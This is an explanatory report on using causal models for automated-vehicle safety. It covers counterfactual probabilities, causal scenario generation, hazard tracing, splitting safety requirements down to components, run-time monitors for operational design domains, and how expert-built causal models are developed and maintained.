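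There is much less evidence on how conditions such as rain affect automated vehicles. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) searched crash records for conditions that tend to occur together. In the strongest association it found, 68% of crashes involving a driver assistance system and no unusual road conditions happened on a wet surface, 6.6 times the share among all crashes in the data. This could mean that the systems cope badly with wet roads, but the same pattern would also appear if people switched them on more often in the rain.

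Jang also describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Crashes were less likely for the automated vehicles in most matched situations, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. These results are a good reason to test automated vehicles in low light, but they don't establish that low light causes the extra crashes, since part of the difference could come from how much the vehicles drive at those hours.

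Teoh and colleagues met this limit when they compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes, or 3%, happened on wet roads, compared with 5% of human drivers' crashes. In the dark, the shares were 41% for Waymo and 27% for human drivers. They say these shares can't be read as relative risks because they had no mileage by road surface or lighting for either group. Waymo's cars might drive more at night, for example. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, by location and by whether a human is supervising. To estimate how rain affects an automated vehicle's risk, researchers would also need mileage by weather and speed.

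## How does the model help to find hazards, set requirements and choose tests?

A developer who knows that driving fast in the rain leads to more hard braking must still find hazards unrelated to speed, specify how well the camera software must perform, and decide which of thousands of other combinations of conditions to test. Researchers have proposed using causal models for all three tasks. They have tried out test selection in simulators, but most of their published work on hazards and requirements consists of worked examples.

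### Necessary and sufficient causes

In the invented trip records from the last section, drivers braked hard on 20 of every 1,000 fast trips in the rain and on 2 of every 1,000 slow ones. A tester could ask two counterfactual questions about these trips.

The probability of necessity (PN) concerns trips on which the driver went fast and braked hard. It is the chance that there would have been no hard braking if the driver had gone slowly. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns trips on which the driver went slowly and did not brake hard. It is the chance that there would have been hard braking if the driver had gone fast. Write X = 1 for fast and X = 0 for slow, Y = 1 for hard braking and Y = 0 for none, and Y_x for what would have happened at speed x:

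PN = P(Y_0 = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y_1 = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

No driver makes the same trip at both speeds, so the records alone can't answer either question. Two assumptions make it possible. Exogeneity means here that the fast and slow trips in the rain would have had the same rate of hard braking if everyone had driven at the same speed. Monotonicity means that driving fast never prevents a hard stop that would have happened at low speed. If both hold, 1,000 rainy trips divide up like this:

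| What would happen | Trips |
|---|---|
| Hard braking at either speed | 2 |
| Hard braking only if driven fast | 18 |
| No hard braking at either speed | 980 |

If everyone drove fast, there would be 20 hard stops, 18 of which would not have happened at low speed. If everyone drove slowly, 998 trips would pass without a hard stop, and 18 of those would have had one at high speed. So

PN = 18 / 20 = 0.9

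PS = 18 / 998 ≈ 0.018

Because PN is high, speed is the first cause to suspect after a hard stop in the rain. But PS is low, so a tester who only simulates fast driving in the rain will see no hard stop in 98% of runs, because a hard stop usually requires some other condition as well.

Monotonicity could fail if impatient drivers overtake a slow car and cut in front of it, causing hard stops that a faster car would avoid. That would matter little here, since there are only 2 hard stops per 1,000 slow trips. Without assuming monotonicity, PN lies between 0.9 and 1, and PS between 0.018 and 0.020.

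Exogeneity matters more. Suppose people who drive fast in the rain are also reckless in other ways, and would have braked hard on 10 of every 1,000 trips even at low speed. Speed would then account for only half of their hard stops, and PN would be 0.5. A simulator avoids this problem because the tester can run the same trip twice and change only the speed, but the result applies to simulated traffic, which may differ from real traffic.

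### Searching for hot spots

Maier and colleagues propose using these two probabilities to search a causal model for dangerous combinations of conditions. For a target variable such as whether the sensors miss an obstacle, the developer picks a small set of conditions that might affect it. The computer then calculates PN and PS for different values of those conditions. The values where the results peak are "hot spots", and the developer considers each as a possible test.

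Suppose, with more invented numbers, that a lorry has stopped just beyond a bend. In the rain, drivers who meet it brake hard on 600 of every 1,000 fast trips and 50 of every 1,000 slow ones.

| Situation in the rain | PN of driving fast | PS of driving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trip | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Lorry stopped beyond a bend | 0.92 | 0.58 |

PN hardly changes, but PS is about 30 times higher. Driving fast is now enough to cause a hard stop on most trips that would otherwise not have had one, so this is a much better test than rain and speed alone.

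The search is meant to find both edge cases and corner cases. An edge case is rare but predictable, such as driving at the top permitted speed in the heaviest permitted rain. In a corner case, several ordinary values combine to cause an unexpected problem. A tester can identify edge cases from a list of limits, because they lie at the ends of the ranges, but the list doesn't help with finding corner cases.

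Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the number of combinations is still a problem. The 20 attributes in the earlier example give 72,960 combinations of three values, and the computer needs both probabilities for each. The causal graph can shorten the list. If rain affects stopping distance only through friction, a search that already includes friction can leave out rain. But the search must include rain if rain also shortens the camera's view. Maier and colleagues expect the graph to limit the growth in combinations only partly.

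They also leave open how high PN or PS must be before a combination deserves a test, and the search itself is still only a proposal. A peak doesn't show how bad the outcome would be. A hard stop that spills a passenger's coffee counts the same as one that ends in a crash, so the developer still has to consider severity, how often the situation occurs and whether anyone could avert the harm.

### Generating tests in simulators

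Other researchers have built causal tools that generate tests. Zhao, Yu and Du (2024), in *Risk Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems based on Causal Bayesian Networks*, started with more than 300,000 crash records from Maryland. An algorithm searched for arrows that fitted the data. The researchers required some arrows and ruled out others based on what they already knew, such as that the time of day affects the light. They also grouped the crashes to find conditions that often occur together, such as heavy rain and a flooded road, or a setting sun and a slippery road.

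Their program takes an ordinary scene in the CARLA driving simulator, such as one car following another, and adds one of these groups of conditions. It uses the network to work out which dangerous actions are likely in those conditions, then adds them to the scene. In one resulting test, the automated car follows another on an unlit road on a rainy night. The car in front moves over to avoid an obstacle, and the automated car hits it.

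The program produced 89 risky scenarios from five ordinary scenes. The researchers compared it with random changes and with DriveFuzz, a tool that alters scenes according to how well the car drives.

| Method | Attempts per risky scenario | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Bayesian network | 1.2 | 45 minutes |
| DriveFuzz | 1.98 | 62 minutes |
| Random changes | 3.1 | 142 minutes |

These times exclude the five hours it took to build the network. Zhao and colleagues report a saving of about 35 seconds per scenario over DriveFuzz, so a developer would have to generate more than 500 scenarios to recover the five hours. That is quite possible, since the network can be reused.

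It is harder to tell whether the causal arrows helped. The program looks up which actions tend to accompany, say, a wet and unlit road in the crash records. This requires only associations, so an ordinary Bayesian network could do it too, but the experiment didn't include one. The advantage over random changes might come entirely from using crash data. The paper's text also describes two p-values from its checks on the arrows as close to zero, but its table gives them as 0.421 and 0.231.

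*Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2022) uses a Bayesian network to link the sequence of events in a crash to the surrounding conditions. The aim is to build a descriptive library of scenarios, without making causal claims. This may be enough for a developer who only wants realistic scenes to test.

The gains are larger in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which describes Causal-Fuzzer, a tool that uses causal relationships to guide its changes to each scenario. In simulated tests of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it found more varied violations, averaging 98.4 against 42.4 for the best other method. It reached its first critical scenario after 32.1 attempts on average, compared with 71.5. It also covered more causal relationships, 12.9 against 6.8, as one would expect of a tool designed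 around them.

These results are good evidence that the tools can find failures quickly in a simulator, but neither experiment set a limit for an ODD. If the car fails on an unlit road in the rain, the developer still must decide whether to improve the car, slow it down or keep it off such roads.

### Tracing a hazard back to its causes

Engineers already have methods for finding hazards. One applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each thing the vehicle should do. For braking, this gives no braking, braking too hard and braking too gently. Another is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident.

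In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, the York group proposes the SCWM for what it calls "traceable hazard analysis". To see what tracing a hazard through a causal graph could involve, suppose that the Detroit shuttle might fail to stop for someone on a crossing. Working backwards gives at least two paths:

low sun and wet street → glare → late detection → failure to stop

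wet street → low friction → long stopping distance → failure to stop

The wet street is on both paths, like the heavy rain in the bus example. The developer can also use the paths to find remedies, such as fitting a camera that handles glare better, or making the shuttle slow down on wet streets, which would help with both problems.

A fault tree could include the same wet street under both branches, but its events normally either happen or don't. An SCM can also contain quantities such as speed and friction, so the engineer can calculate how much slower the shuttle must go to make up for detecting people 10 metres later. But the graph contains only the causes somebody thought of. These two paths wouldn't prompt an engineer to ask whether the shuttle might stop correctly and then set off too soon.

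System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed to raise such questions. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, including people and organisations as well as machines. Next they take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. For the shuttle's brakes, there are four possibilities:

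- The shuttle doesn't brake for a person on the crossing.
- It brakes hard for no reason with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes for the person, but too late.
- It stops in time but releases the brakes while the person is still crossing.

Finally, the analysts look for ways each of these could happen. Waymo's school bus fault resembles the last one, because the cars stopped and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

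In *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis*, Riccardi, Compare and colleagues (2025) use STPA to find hazards and an SCM to estimate how bad each one could be. They say that STPA finds accident scenarios that traditional methods miss, but the comparisons they cite come from a handbook by STPA's developers. Its weakness, they say, is that it relies on analysts' judgement and gives no probabilities, which makes it hard to decide what to fix first.

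Their case is a railway line in northern Italy that is introducing hydrogen trains. STPA identified several unsafe ways to release hydrogen, such as a safety valve that vents the gas while the train is in a tunnel. The researchers then modelled how far from a leak the gas stays concentrated enough to burn. The causes in the model include the speed of the escaping gas, the turbulence of the air and the space available for the gas to disperse.

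They next looked for causes they might have missed. An Austen plot shows how strong an unknown confounder would have to be to change an estimate by a given amount, and marks the strength of the known ones for comparison. Their plot showed that an unknown confounder as strong as the available space could change their result. The experts discussed what it might be and suggested humidity, which had not come up in the STPA.

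| Model | Effect of turbulence on the danger distance | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without humidity | 1.133 | 1.058 to 1.205 |
| With humidity | 1.205 | 1.108 to 1.361 |

The intervals overlap, so the evidence that humidity matters is weak. The experts still decided to include it in more detailed simulations. They could not have identified humidity from the chart alone, but the chart gave them a reason to keep looking and a rough idea of how strong the missing cause would have to be.

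Riccardi and colleagues also used the model to estimate how likely it was that hydrogen that escaped in the open air near a source of sparks, and didn't catch fire, would have caught fire in a tunnel with the ceiling within half a metre of the leak. The estimate for this counterfactual was 9%, compared with an initial 5% chance of fire in the open. They concluded that releases in tunnels need closer study, which the analysts might well have guessed without a model. The work supported the design of the trains before there were any field data to check it against.

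For an ODD, STPA and a causal model are useful for different tasks. STPA would help the shuttle's developer notice that the shuttle might set off too soon, and a causal model could then estimate how often poor light would make it do so.

### From missed frames to a crash

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) follows an error through a car's own software as the car approaches a stationary vehicle. Neither the crossing example nor the rail study does this. STEAM is the paper's model of how errors lead to harm, and MoSAFE is its method for applying that model to a particular design.

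They start with what the car must not do. In their main example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) when it begins to brake gently for a vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Then the braking stops for a while. A short interruption is harmless, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but a long one makes a collision unavoidable. From the laws of motion, they calculate the worst that can happen for a given total interruption:

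| Total time without braking | Worst impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 seconds | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 seconds | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 seconds | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 seconds | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 seconds | 15 m/s | S3 |

The severity classes come from ISO 26262 and run from S0, the mildest, to S3, the most serious.

Next they trace the interruption back through the software. The planner stops braking if the tracker, which follows objects over time, reports that the road is clear. The tracker does this only if the detector fails to see the vehicle in several frames in a row. The chain is

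missed frames → lost track → no braking → collision

Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that this chain is a simple SCM, in which each variable records whether a pattern of errors has occurred. It is also a fault tree. The new element is that the events are patterns over time, because a single missed frame is almost never dangerous.

Engineers can analyse the planner and tracker as ordinary software, but the tracing ends at the detector, a neural network whose code doesn't show which images it will get wrong. The method instead gives a limit on the detector's errors. At ten frames a second, the car in the example cannot hit the other vehicle if the detector misses fewer than 19 of the 150 frames in the approach.

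The researchers checked this kind of prediction by running the driving software from their own research vehicle in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to match that vehicle, it predicted that 16 missed frames in a row would be safe. They then removed the other vehicle from 23 to 27 consecutive frames, with 100 runs for each number. None of the runs with 23 missed frames ended in a collision, compared with 17% of runs with 24 and all runs with 27.

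The prediction erred on the safe side, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it wasn't braking. The 500 runs took only 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, and the researchers think they would have needed far more runs without the model to identify the worst moment for the frames to go missing. They have modelled other situations in the same way, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a junction with a stop sign, but they checked only this one in the simulator.

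### Passing a safety limit down to a component

A company may promise that its car will crash no more than a certain number of times per million kilometres. The people who train the detector can't do much with that figure, because they need a limit on the detector's own errors.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima get one by dividing the crash limit among driving situations, then among the parts of the vehicle. For each situation they use

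P(crash in situation) ≤ P(dangerous error pattern | situation) × P(situation)

This assumes that the dangerous pattern always causes a crash, which makes the limit stricter than necessary. Driving records can supply the frequency of the situation, so the developer can solve for the error pattern.

In an invented example, a developer accepts one collision with a stationary vehicle per 100 million kilometres, and the car comes up behind such a vehicle every 100 kilometres. The car makes a million approaches over that distance, so the dangerous pattern may occur in only one of them. If the developer allocates half of this limit to the detector and half to everything else, the detector's limit is 0.5 occurrences per million approaches.

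The limit can be split again by weather. Suppose that 10% of approaches take place in rain and that the detector's rate in dry weather is 0.1 per million. The rate r that the developer can allow in rain satisfies

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × r = 0.5

so r is about 4 per million. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need roughly 730,000 rainy test approaches without a single dangerous pattern. If the detector can't meet the limit, the developer can improve it, make the tracker more tolerant of missed frames, or exclude some kinds of rain from the ODD.

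Tracing the error also shows that the requirement for the detector has to limit long runs of missed frames, which an average detection rate doesn't reveal. If a detector finds vehicles in 99% of frames and its misses are scattered at random, the chance of losing 24 of the 56 frames in the simulated approach is practically zero. But if it misses every frame of one vehicle in a hundred, perhaps because of an unusual trailer, it has the same 99% average and causes a collision in one approach out of a hundred.

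The York group also wants to derive requirements from its model, including ones that change with the context. In the earlier braking example, the shuttle's detector would need to pick up a pedestrian at 18 metres on a dry road at 35 mph, 31 metres on a wet road at the same speed, and about 10 metres on a wet road at 20 mph. A single requirement of 31 metres would be safe in all three cases, but it might rule out a cheaper sensor that was good enough for a slow shuttle.

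A physical formula links the wet road to the 31 metres, but no such formula exists for the wet road's effect on the detector. Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that establishing a causal link between a condition and a detection error "does not seem required" for assuring safety, though it could help engineers fix the fault and could strengthen the safety case. ISO 21448 asks developers to identify triggering conditions, but a detector may miss a vehicle because of something in the background or a pattern of noise that nobody can describe. Proving the cause might require two images that differ only in that respect, which may be impossible to produce. Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend dividing the conditions into groups, such as types of vehicle and weather, and measuring the error rate in each.

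This is a serious objection to modelling everything causally. If a developer has tested the detector on enough rainy approaches of the kind the car will meet, the measured miss rate is enough for the safety calculation. But that rate may not hold if the rain changes, as it could when the car moves to another city. A developer who knows that large drops or spray cause the misses can measure those groups separately. Causal knowledge is therefore useful for choosing the groups, even if the rates within them come from ordinary testing.

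The limits in this example are only targets. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain how to estimate a detector's rate from test data, but they don't report one for their own detector. Their method also needs signals between components that engineers can read, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. Some newer designs use neural networks for nearly everything between the camera and the brakes, and pass information in a form that engineers can't interpret. A developer could still set a crash limit for such a car, but couldn't assign part of that limit to a detector, because the car has no separate one.

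## Can a vehicle tell at run time that it has left its operational design domain?

A developer who excludes heavy rain from an ODD needs the vehicle to detect heavy rain when it falls. Some ODD exits are easy to detect, as when a shuttle with satellite positioning and a map leaves downtown Detroit. Others, such as a loss of grip, give only indirect signs. Researchers have used simulators and a test track to try out ways of inferring these conditions, but little published evidence shows how many exits a monitor would miss on public roads.

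### Comparing conditions with the ODD

A monitor repeatedly estimates the current conditions and compares them with the ODD. If they fall outside it, the vehicle can slow down, hand over to a human or stop. Slowing down can bring the vehicle back inside its ODD. On a wet bend with 50 metres of clear sight, the driverless bus from the earlier example is outside its ODD at 20 m/s but inside it at 15.7 m/s. If it snows and the ODD excludes snow altogether, slowing down isn't enough, and the bus needs a safe place to stop.

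Estimating the conditions is harder than comparing them with the ODD, and Shakeri's formal check leaves open how to allow for measurement error. He also separates the conditions at the vehicle's current position from those at other places and times. A monitor has to estimate both, because a vehicle that detects ice only when its wheels are on it has little chance to slow down gently.

*Study of Contactless Computer Vision-based Road Condition Estimation Methods* (Subramanian and Büker, 2024) reviews ways to design ODD monitors, with the loss of friction in bad weather as its main example of leaving the ODD. It emphasises cameras, which can assess the road without touching it. The problems it identifies include a shortage of comprehensive datasets, too few examples of some road conditions, and a lack of techniques for adapting the methods to new settings.

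### Inferring a slippery road

Suppose that 5% of road stretches are slippery. A signal calculated from wheel slip raises an alarm on 90% of the slippery stretches and on 10% of the others. These numbers are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 stretches:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery | 45 | 5 |
| Good grip | 95 | 855 |

After an alarm, the probability that the road is slippery is

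45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

Most alarms are false because slippery stretches are rare. If rain has already raised the probability from 5% to 40%, the same alarm raises it to

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

When there is no alarm, rain also raises the probability of a slippery road from about 0.6% to 7%.

This calculation needs only a Bayesian network, whichever way the arrow between friction and the alarm points.

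*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) proposes a similar use of context. A vehicle should expect patches of ice before it detects any if temperatures are freezing and it has recently rained or snowed, or if there is a bridge in near-freezing weather. The paper divides the ODD into small "µODDs", each with its own expectations, and the vehicle switches between them. A developer could launch a vehicle that is very cautious everywhere, then add more permissive µODDs after testing them. The paper leaves the full Bayesian network for future work.

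### Combining sensors on a test track

A vehicle can estimate friction directly from how its tyres slip, but ordinary driving rarely produces enough slip. A camera works without slip, but lighting can cause errors. *Friction and Road Condition Estimation by Combining Cause- and Effect-Based Methods* (Volkmann, Kortmann and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches in a Bayesian network with ten variables. Five describe the road: pavement type, pavement temperature, precipitation, surface condition and maximum friction. The other five are readings from a camera, an air thermometer, two sensors that detect water thrown up by the front wheels, and a program that estimates friction from the car's motion.

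The network's friction probabilities come from 3,605 measurements. Friction was below 0.45 in 81% of the measurements on wet cobblestones but in practically none on wet asphalt, so "wet road" can be too broad a condition for an ODD. The temperature probabilities come from about 980 million weather-station readings. When the air was between 0 and 5 °C, the pavement was at or below freezing about 8% of the time. Volkmann and colleagues had no data on how precipitation and temperature affect the road surface, so they set those probabilities by hand.

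They then drove a Volkswagen Golf over dry asphalt and over wet cobblestones, concrete and asphalt on a test track. The table shows how often each method was right.

| | Camera alone | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Surface condition (dry, wet or snow) | 41.62% | 71.25% |
| Pavement type | 98.34% | 90.79% |

The camera misclassified wet concrete as snow because the water reflected the bright sky. The network corrected these errors using the air temperature and the water sensors. But the water sensors responded late, which made the network worse than the camera at detecting a change of pavement.

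Nobody knew the true friction during the drive, so Volkmann and colleagues could judge only whether the network's friction estimates were plausible. In simulations with plenty of slip, they measured the errors of the program that estimates friction from motion. When the true friction was between 0.15 and 0.3, the program reported 0.6 or more about 7% of the time. When it was between 0.6 and 0.75, the program reported less than 0.15 about 11% of the time. An ODD monitor that relied on this program alone could therefore miss slippery roads and raise false alarms.

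The need for slip remains a problem in newer work. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) compared several methods that all rely on high slip, so it used a simulation with aggressive driving and abrupt changes in friction. According to the paper, the methods will probably perform worse in ordinary driving.

### Predicting what slowing down will change

The monitor needs causal assumptions when it has to predict the effect of a response. Slowing down doesn't make the road less slippery, but it shortens the stopping distance. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, the bus needs about 112 metres to stop from 20 m/s and about 50 metres from 13 m/s.

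A monitor that learned only associations could treat its own actions as evidence about the road. Suppose that human drivers go slowly on 80% of slippery stretches and 20% of the others (also invented), so that slow driving in their records is evidence of a slippery road. An alarm raises the probability of a slippery road to 32%, and the monitor slows the vehicle down. If it then treats the low speed as new evidence, the probability rises to about 65%, even though there is no new information about the road. In a causal model, the monitor represents the slowdown as do(speed = slow), which removes the arrow from friction to speed, so the probability stays at 32%.

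Slowing down can also stop the alarm, because tyres slip less when the vehicle drives gently. If the monitor's model treats the signal as equally sensitive at all speeds, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability that the road is slippery from 32% back to 5%, and the vehicle speeds up again. If the model instead includes the signal's low-speed performance, with 20% of slippery stretches detected and false alarms on 2% of the others, the probability falls only to about 28%. An ordinary Bayesian network can also include this effect, if someone thinks to add it. Volkmann and colleagues use a simpler solution: they ignore the friction program whenever there is too little slip.

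Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate a speed limit from the effects of rain. Rain leaves a film of water that reduces friction, and it shortens the range of the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Their monitor sets the limit so that the car can stop within the lidar's range, and lowers it further if the tyres might lose contact with the road. The method resembles the bus model, except that it gives each intensity of rain a single friction value instead of a range.

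| Rain (mm per hour) | Lidar range | Friction | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 m | 0.8 | 60 km/h |
| 2.5 | 90 m | 0.41 | 41 km/h |
| 8 | 105 m | 0.378 | 43 km/h |
| 16 | 120 m | 0.348 | 47 km/h |

Once it is raining, the speed limit rises as the rain gets heavier, even though friction falls. The increase must therefore come from the lidar ranges, which the researchers calculated from reflections off a car 40 metres away. Those reflections were weakest in light rain, and a developer should find out why before letting a vehicle drive faster in heavier rain.

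In Yu and colleagues' simulation, the limit drops as soon as light rain begins, and the car slows down. This shows that the car can follow the limit, but not how quickly or accurately it could measure rain on a real road. They also demonstrated monitoring of traffic rules and road defects, and planned to test on real roads next.

### A confidence score for a self-parking car

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) develops a monitor for automated valet parking. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off point, and the car drives itself to a free space. It must not hit pedestrians, and it relies on a neural network to detect them and trigger the emergency brake.

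They build the monitor's Bayesian network in four steps:

1. They list the car's abilities and the conditions each depends on. For example, detecting an obstacle depends on the weather, the lighting and the angle of the sun.
2. They identify the events that lead to a hazard and the events that follow it, then link each event to measurable conditions. Fog can affect detection, for instance, and a wet surface can affect braking.
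3. They connect the events in a fault tree, using "and" and "or".
4. They turn each event into a variable and each connection into an arrow. Experts set the first probabilities, and simulations can refine them.

The method multiplies the probabilities of events joined by "and". This is correct only if the events are independent, which they aren't if rain impairs both detection and braking.

The paper also uses an ontology, aligned with ASAM's OpenODD, to record how these pieces relate. One entry defines heavy rain as 0.77 cm or more per hour. Other entries link conditions to hazards, hazards to claims in the safety case, and claims to confidence scores. Software can check the entries for contradictions and find the relevant ones while the car is driving.

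The scores cover three kinds of evidence:

- Training data: the developer calculates what share of the samples contain relevant scenarios. If 2,000 of 10,000 images show pedestrians in rain, for example, the share for that scenario is 0.2.
- The neural network: the developer runs it several times with random parts switched off. If its answers vary a lot, it is uncertain.
- Testing: the developer compares the neural network's output with the correct answers and checks whether the test data are suitable.

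While the car is driving, the monitor enters the observed conditions e and calculates the probability of a claim q:

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e)

The causal analysis determines which variables and arrows the network contains, but this calculation is ordinary Bayesian updating, like the slip alarm. The monitor doesn't use it to predict whether slowing down would be safer than stopping.

It is also unclear what a low score means, because Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe the score both as the likelihood of correct behaviour and as trust in the evidence. These can differ, since a detector might work well in fog even though nobody has tested it there. A low score would still be a good reason for caution, but it would not show that the detector was failing.

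The paper demonstrates the monitor in the CARLA simulator. A script changed the weather, and the monitor combined weather, road type and speed into a score as the car drove. This shows that the parts can work together. The paper doesn't report how often the monitor missed an exit from the domain or raised a false alarm, or how long detection took. It also doesn't test whether low scores predict missed pedestrians.

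Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also used simulations to refine the limits of the ODD, but some of the resulting rules conflict. Under the same lighting, fog and sun conditions, one rule puts all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour. A developer would have to resolve such conflicts before a car could use the rules.

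### Generating a monitor from the causal model

The York group wants to derive run-time monitors from its structural causal world model. For the bus, this could mean calculating the speed limits in advance and storing them in a table. The bus would measure the rain and how far it can see clearly, then look up the limit. The model would also determine which measurements the monitor needs.

According to Zou, a vehicle must also detect when the assumptions behind its safety evidence no longer hold, and work out the consequences. Suppose dirt on the camera cuts the bus's view of a wet road from 50 metres to 25. A dirty-camera alarm would report the problem, but the causal model could also give the new speed limit of 10.7 m/s, down from 15.7.

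A monitor generated from the causal model would use the same definitions as the rest of the safety work, but it would also contain the model's mistakes. For example, a monitor generated from the bus model would not account for the loss of grip at higher speeds on wet roads. An independent check, such as comparing predicted stopping distances with actual ones, would be more likely to reveal the error.

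The monitoring part remains a proposal. The published example in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* illustrates the method but does not measure how well a monitor performs on the road. More generally, *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* found that relatively few robots and automated vehicles have an architecture built directly on causal models, which it attributes largely to people treating such models as external tools for examining data or systems.

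### Missed exits, false alarms and delay

A developer can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the monitor will then miss more exits or detect them later. If the bus checks the slip signal once a second with a 10% false-alarm rate, it would have more than 300 false alarms an hour. If it responds only after three alarms in a row, and the errors are independent, the chance of a false response at any given moment on a good road falls to 0.1%. But the chance that three checks on a slippery road all raise an alarm is only 73%, and the bus travels 40 metres at 20 m/s in the two seconds between the first check and the third.

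Repeated checks help much less when the same cause keeps producing the same error. In the test-track drive, the sky's reflection kept misleading the camera, so taking more pictures of the same wet concrete would not have solved the problem. The water sensors and thermometer helped because a bright reflection doesn't affect them.

The starting probabilities matter too. Volkmann and colleagues gave all pavement types equal probability, and did the same for precipitation and no precipitation, because unequal values made the network worse at recognising less likely conditions. In the slip example, starting from 50% instead of 5% would raise the probability after an alarm from 32% to 90%. The monitor would catch more slippery roads but respond to many more false alarms.

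The probability of having left the domain that should trigger a response depends on the response. Slowing down slightly usually does little harm, so a 32% probability might be enough to justify it. Stopping in a motorway lane can be dangerous and should require a higher probability. Failing to detect that the vehicle has left its domain also carries risks, which the safety case must include.

Even a correct detection can come too late. Volkmann and colleagues' camera classified the road up to about 6.3 metres ahead of the front tyres, which a car at 20 m/s covers in 0.3 seconds. A warning based on the temperature and a bridge ahead could come much earlier, though it would be less certain.

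### Conditions the model leaves out

Volkmann and colleagues' network classifies the road surface as dry, wet or snowy. It has no separate class for ice, so on an icy road it still divides all its probability among those three conditions.

Bayesian updating can hide the fact that a condition is missing from the model. Suppose the model includes only dry and wet roads, initially treated as equally likely, and a set of sensor readings would occur once in 10,000 times on a dry road and once in 100,000 on a wet one. Given those readings, the monitor calculates a 91% probability that the road is dry. But the readings fit neither condition well, and the real cause might be spilt oil.

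A monitor can look for signs that the vehicle has left its operational design domain by checking both P(e), the overall probability of the readings, and the probability of each condition. If P(e) is extremely low, the vehicle could slow down even without identifying the problem. Rare but harmless combinations of readings would also make it slow down.

Developers can add missing variables after studying failures. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) added traffic density to its model as a condition linked to missed objects. It also considered whether vehicles were parked, stopped or moving, but rejected this as a triggering condition for missed objects. Such analysis improves the next version of the model, but it doesn't help a vehicle that encounters a missing condition before developers add it. Checking for unusual readings wouldn't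 always help either, because a police officer hidden behind passing cars, as in the Waymo collision, might not produce any.

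## Where do the graph and its numbers come from, and how can they be wrong?

A causal model's graph and numbers can come from experts, earlier safety analyses, recorded data, simulators or, more recently, language models. Data can expose some mistakes in them, but a wrong graph can fit the data perfectly.

### Experts and existing safety analyses

*CausalOps* (Maier, Schlattl and colleagues, 2023) draws on a publicly funded project in Bavaria to describe how experts build a causal model. Its example is a hypothetical emergency braking system. A moderator asks the experts what hazardous things the system might do and what could cause its known weaknesses. Sensor engineers know how weather affects detection, planning engineers know when the system activates, and physicists know how friction affects braking.

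The researchers found group discussions valuable for choosing variables, because participants raised combinations of conditions that departments working separately might have missed. They found it useful to interview experts one at a time about the arrows, equations and probabilities. These are impressions from one project, which didn't compare its models with models built in other ways.

The team can also reuse earlier hazard analyses and risk assessments, but a hazard that the original analysts missed will be missing from the graph too.

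Experts may disagree about the numbers. Suppose three engineers put the chance of very low friction on a wet road at 1%, 5% and 20%. The average is about 9%, but one engineer may be picturing drizzle and another standing water. In the Delphi method, which Maier and colleagues mention as an option, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. If they also give their reasons, the developer may discover that the model needs a variable for water depth, a finding that would be more useful than the average.

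### CausalOps

The eight-step development cycle from 2022 covered building a model. CausalOps adds what happens once people start using it, borrowing from the way companies continually update software. It has seven stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example for the braking system |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange | The customer sets the purpose, and a project manager finds the experts | Study emergency braking on German motorways |
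| Create | Experts and engineers build the model | Add the effects of rain and fog on detection |
| Test | Engineers check it against the requirements and data | Check that intense rain makes a crash more likely |
| Publish | Developers release a version and explain its limits | Give the safety team the model |
| Operate | Users put questions to it | Ask how likely a collision is at a given level of rain and fog |
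| Monitor | Users look for errors | Notice that predictions differ from simulations at some times of day |
| Document | Everyone records their work throughout | Record why the experts chose each arrow |

The eight roles are stakeholder, project manager, moderator, domain expert, knowledge engineer, data engineer, developer and user, and one person can fill several. The knowledge engineer turns the experts' statements into a mathematical model, and the developer turns the model into working software.

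Each release of the model includes a "release configuration", which records the versions of the data, source documents and other documentation that belong with it. Maier and colleagues also want a record of the software tools used, since a change in the tools could change the answers. If the driverless bus from the earlier example gets new tyres, an engineer could use these records to find out which friction measurements came from the old tyres and which speed limits depended on them.

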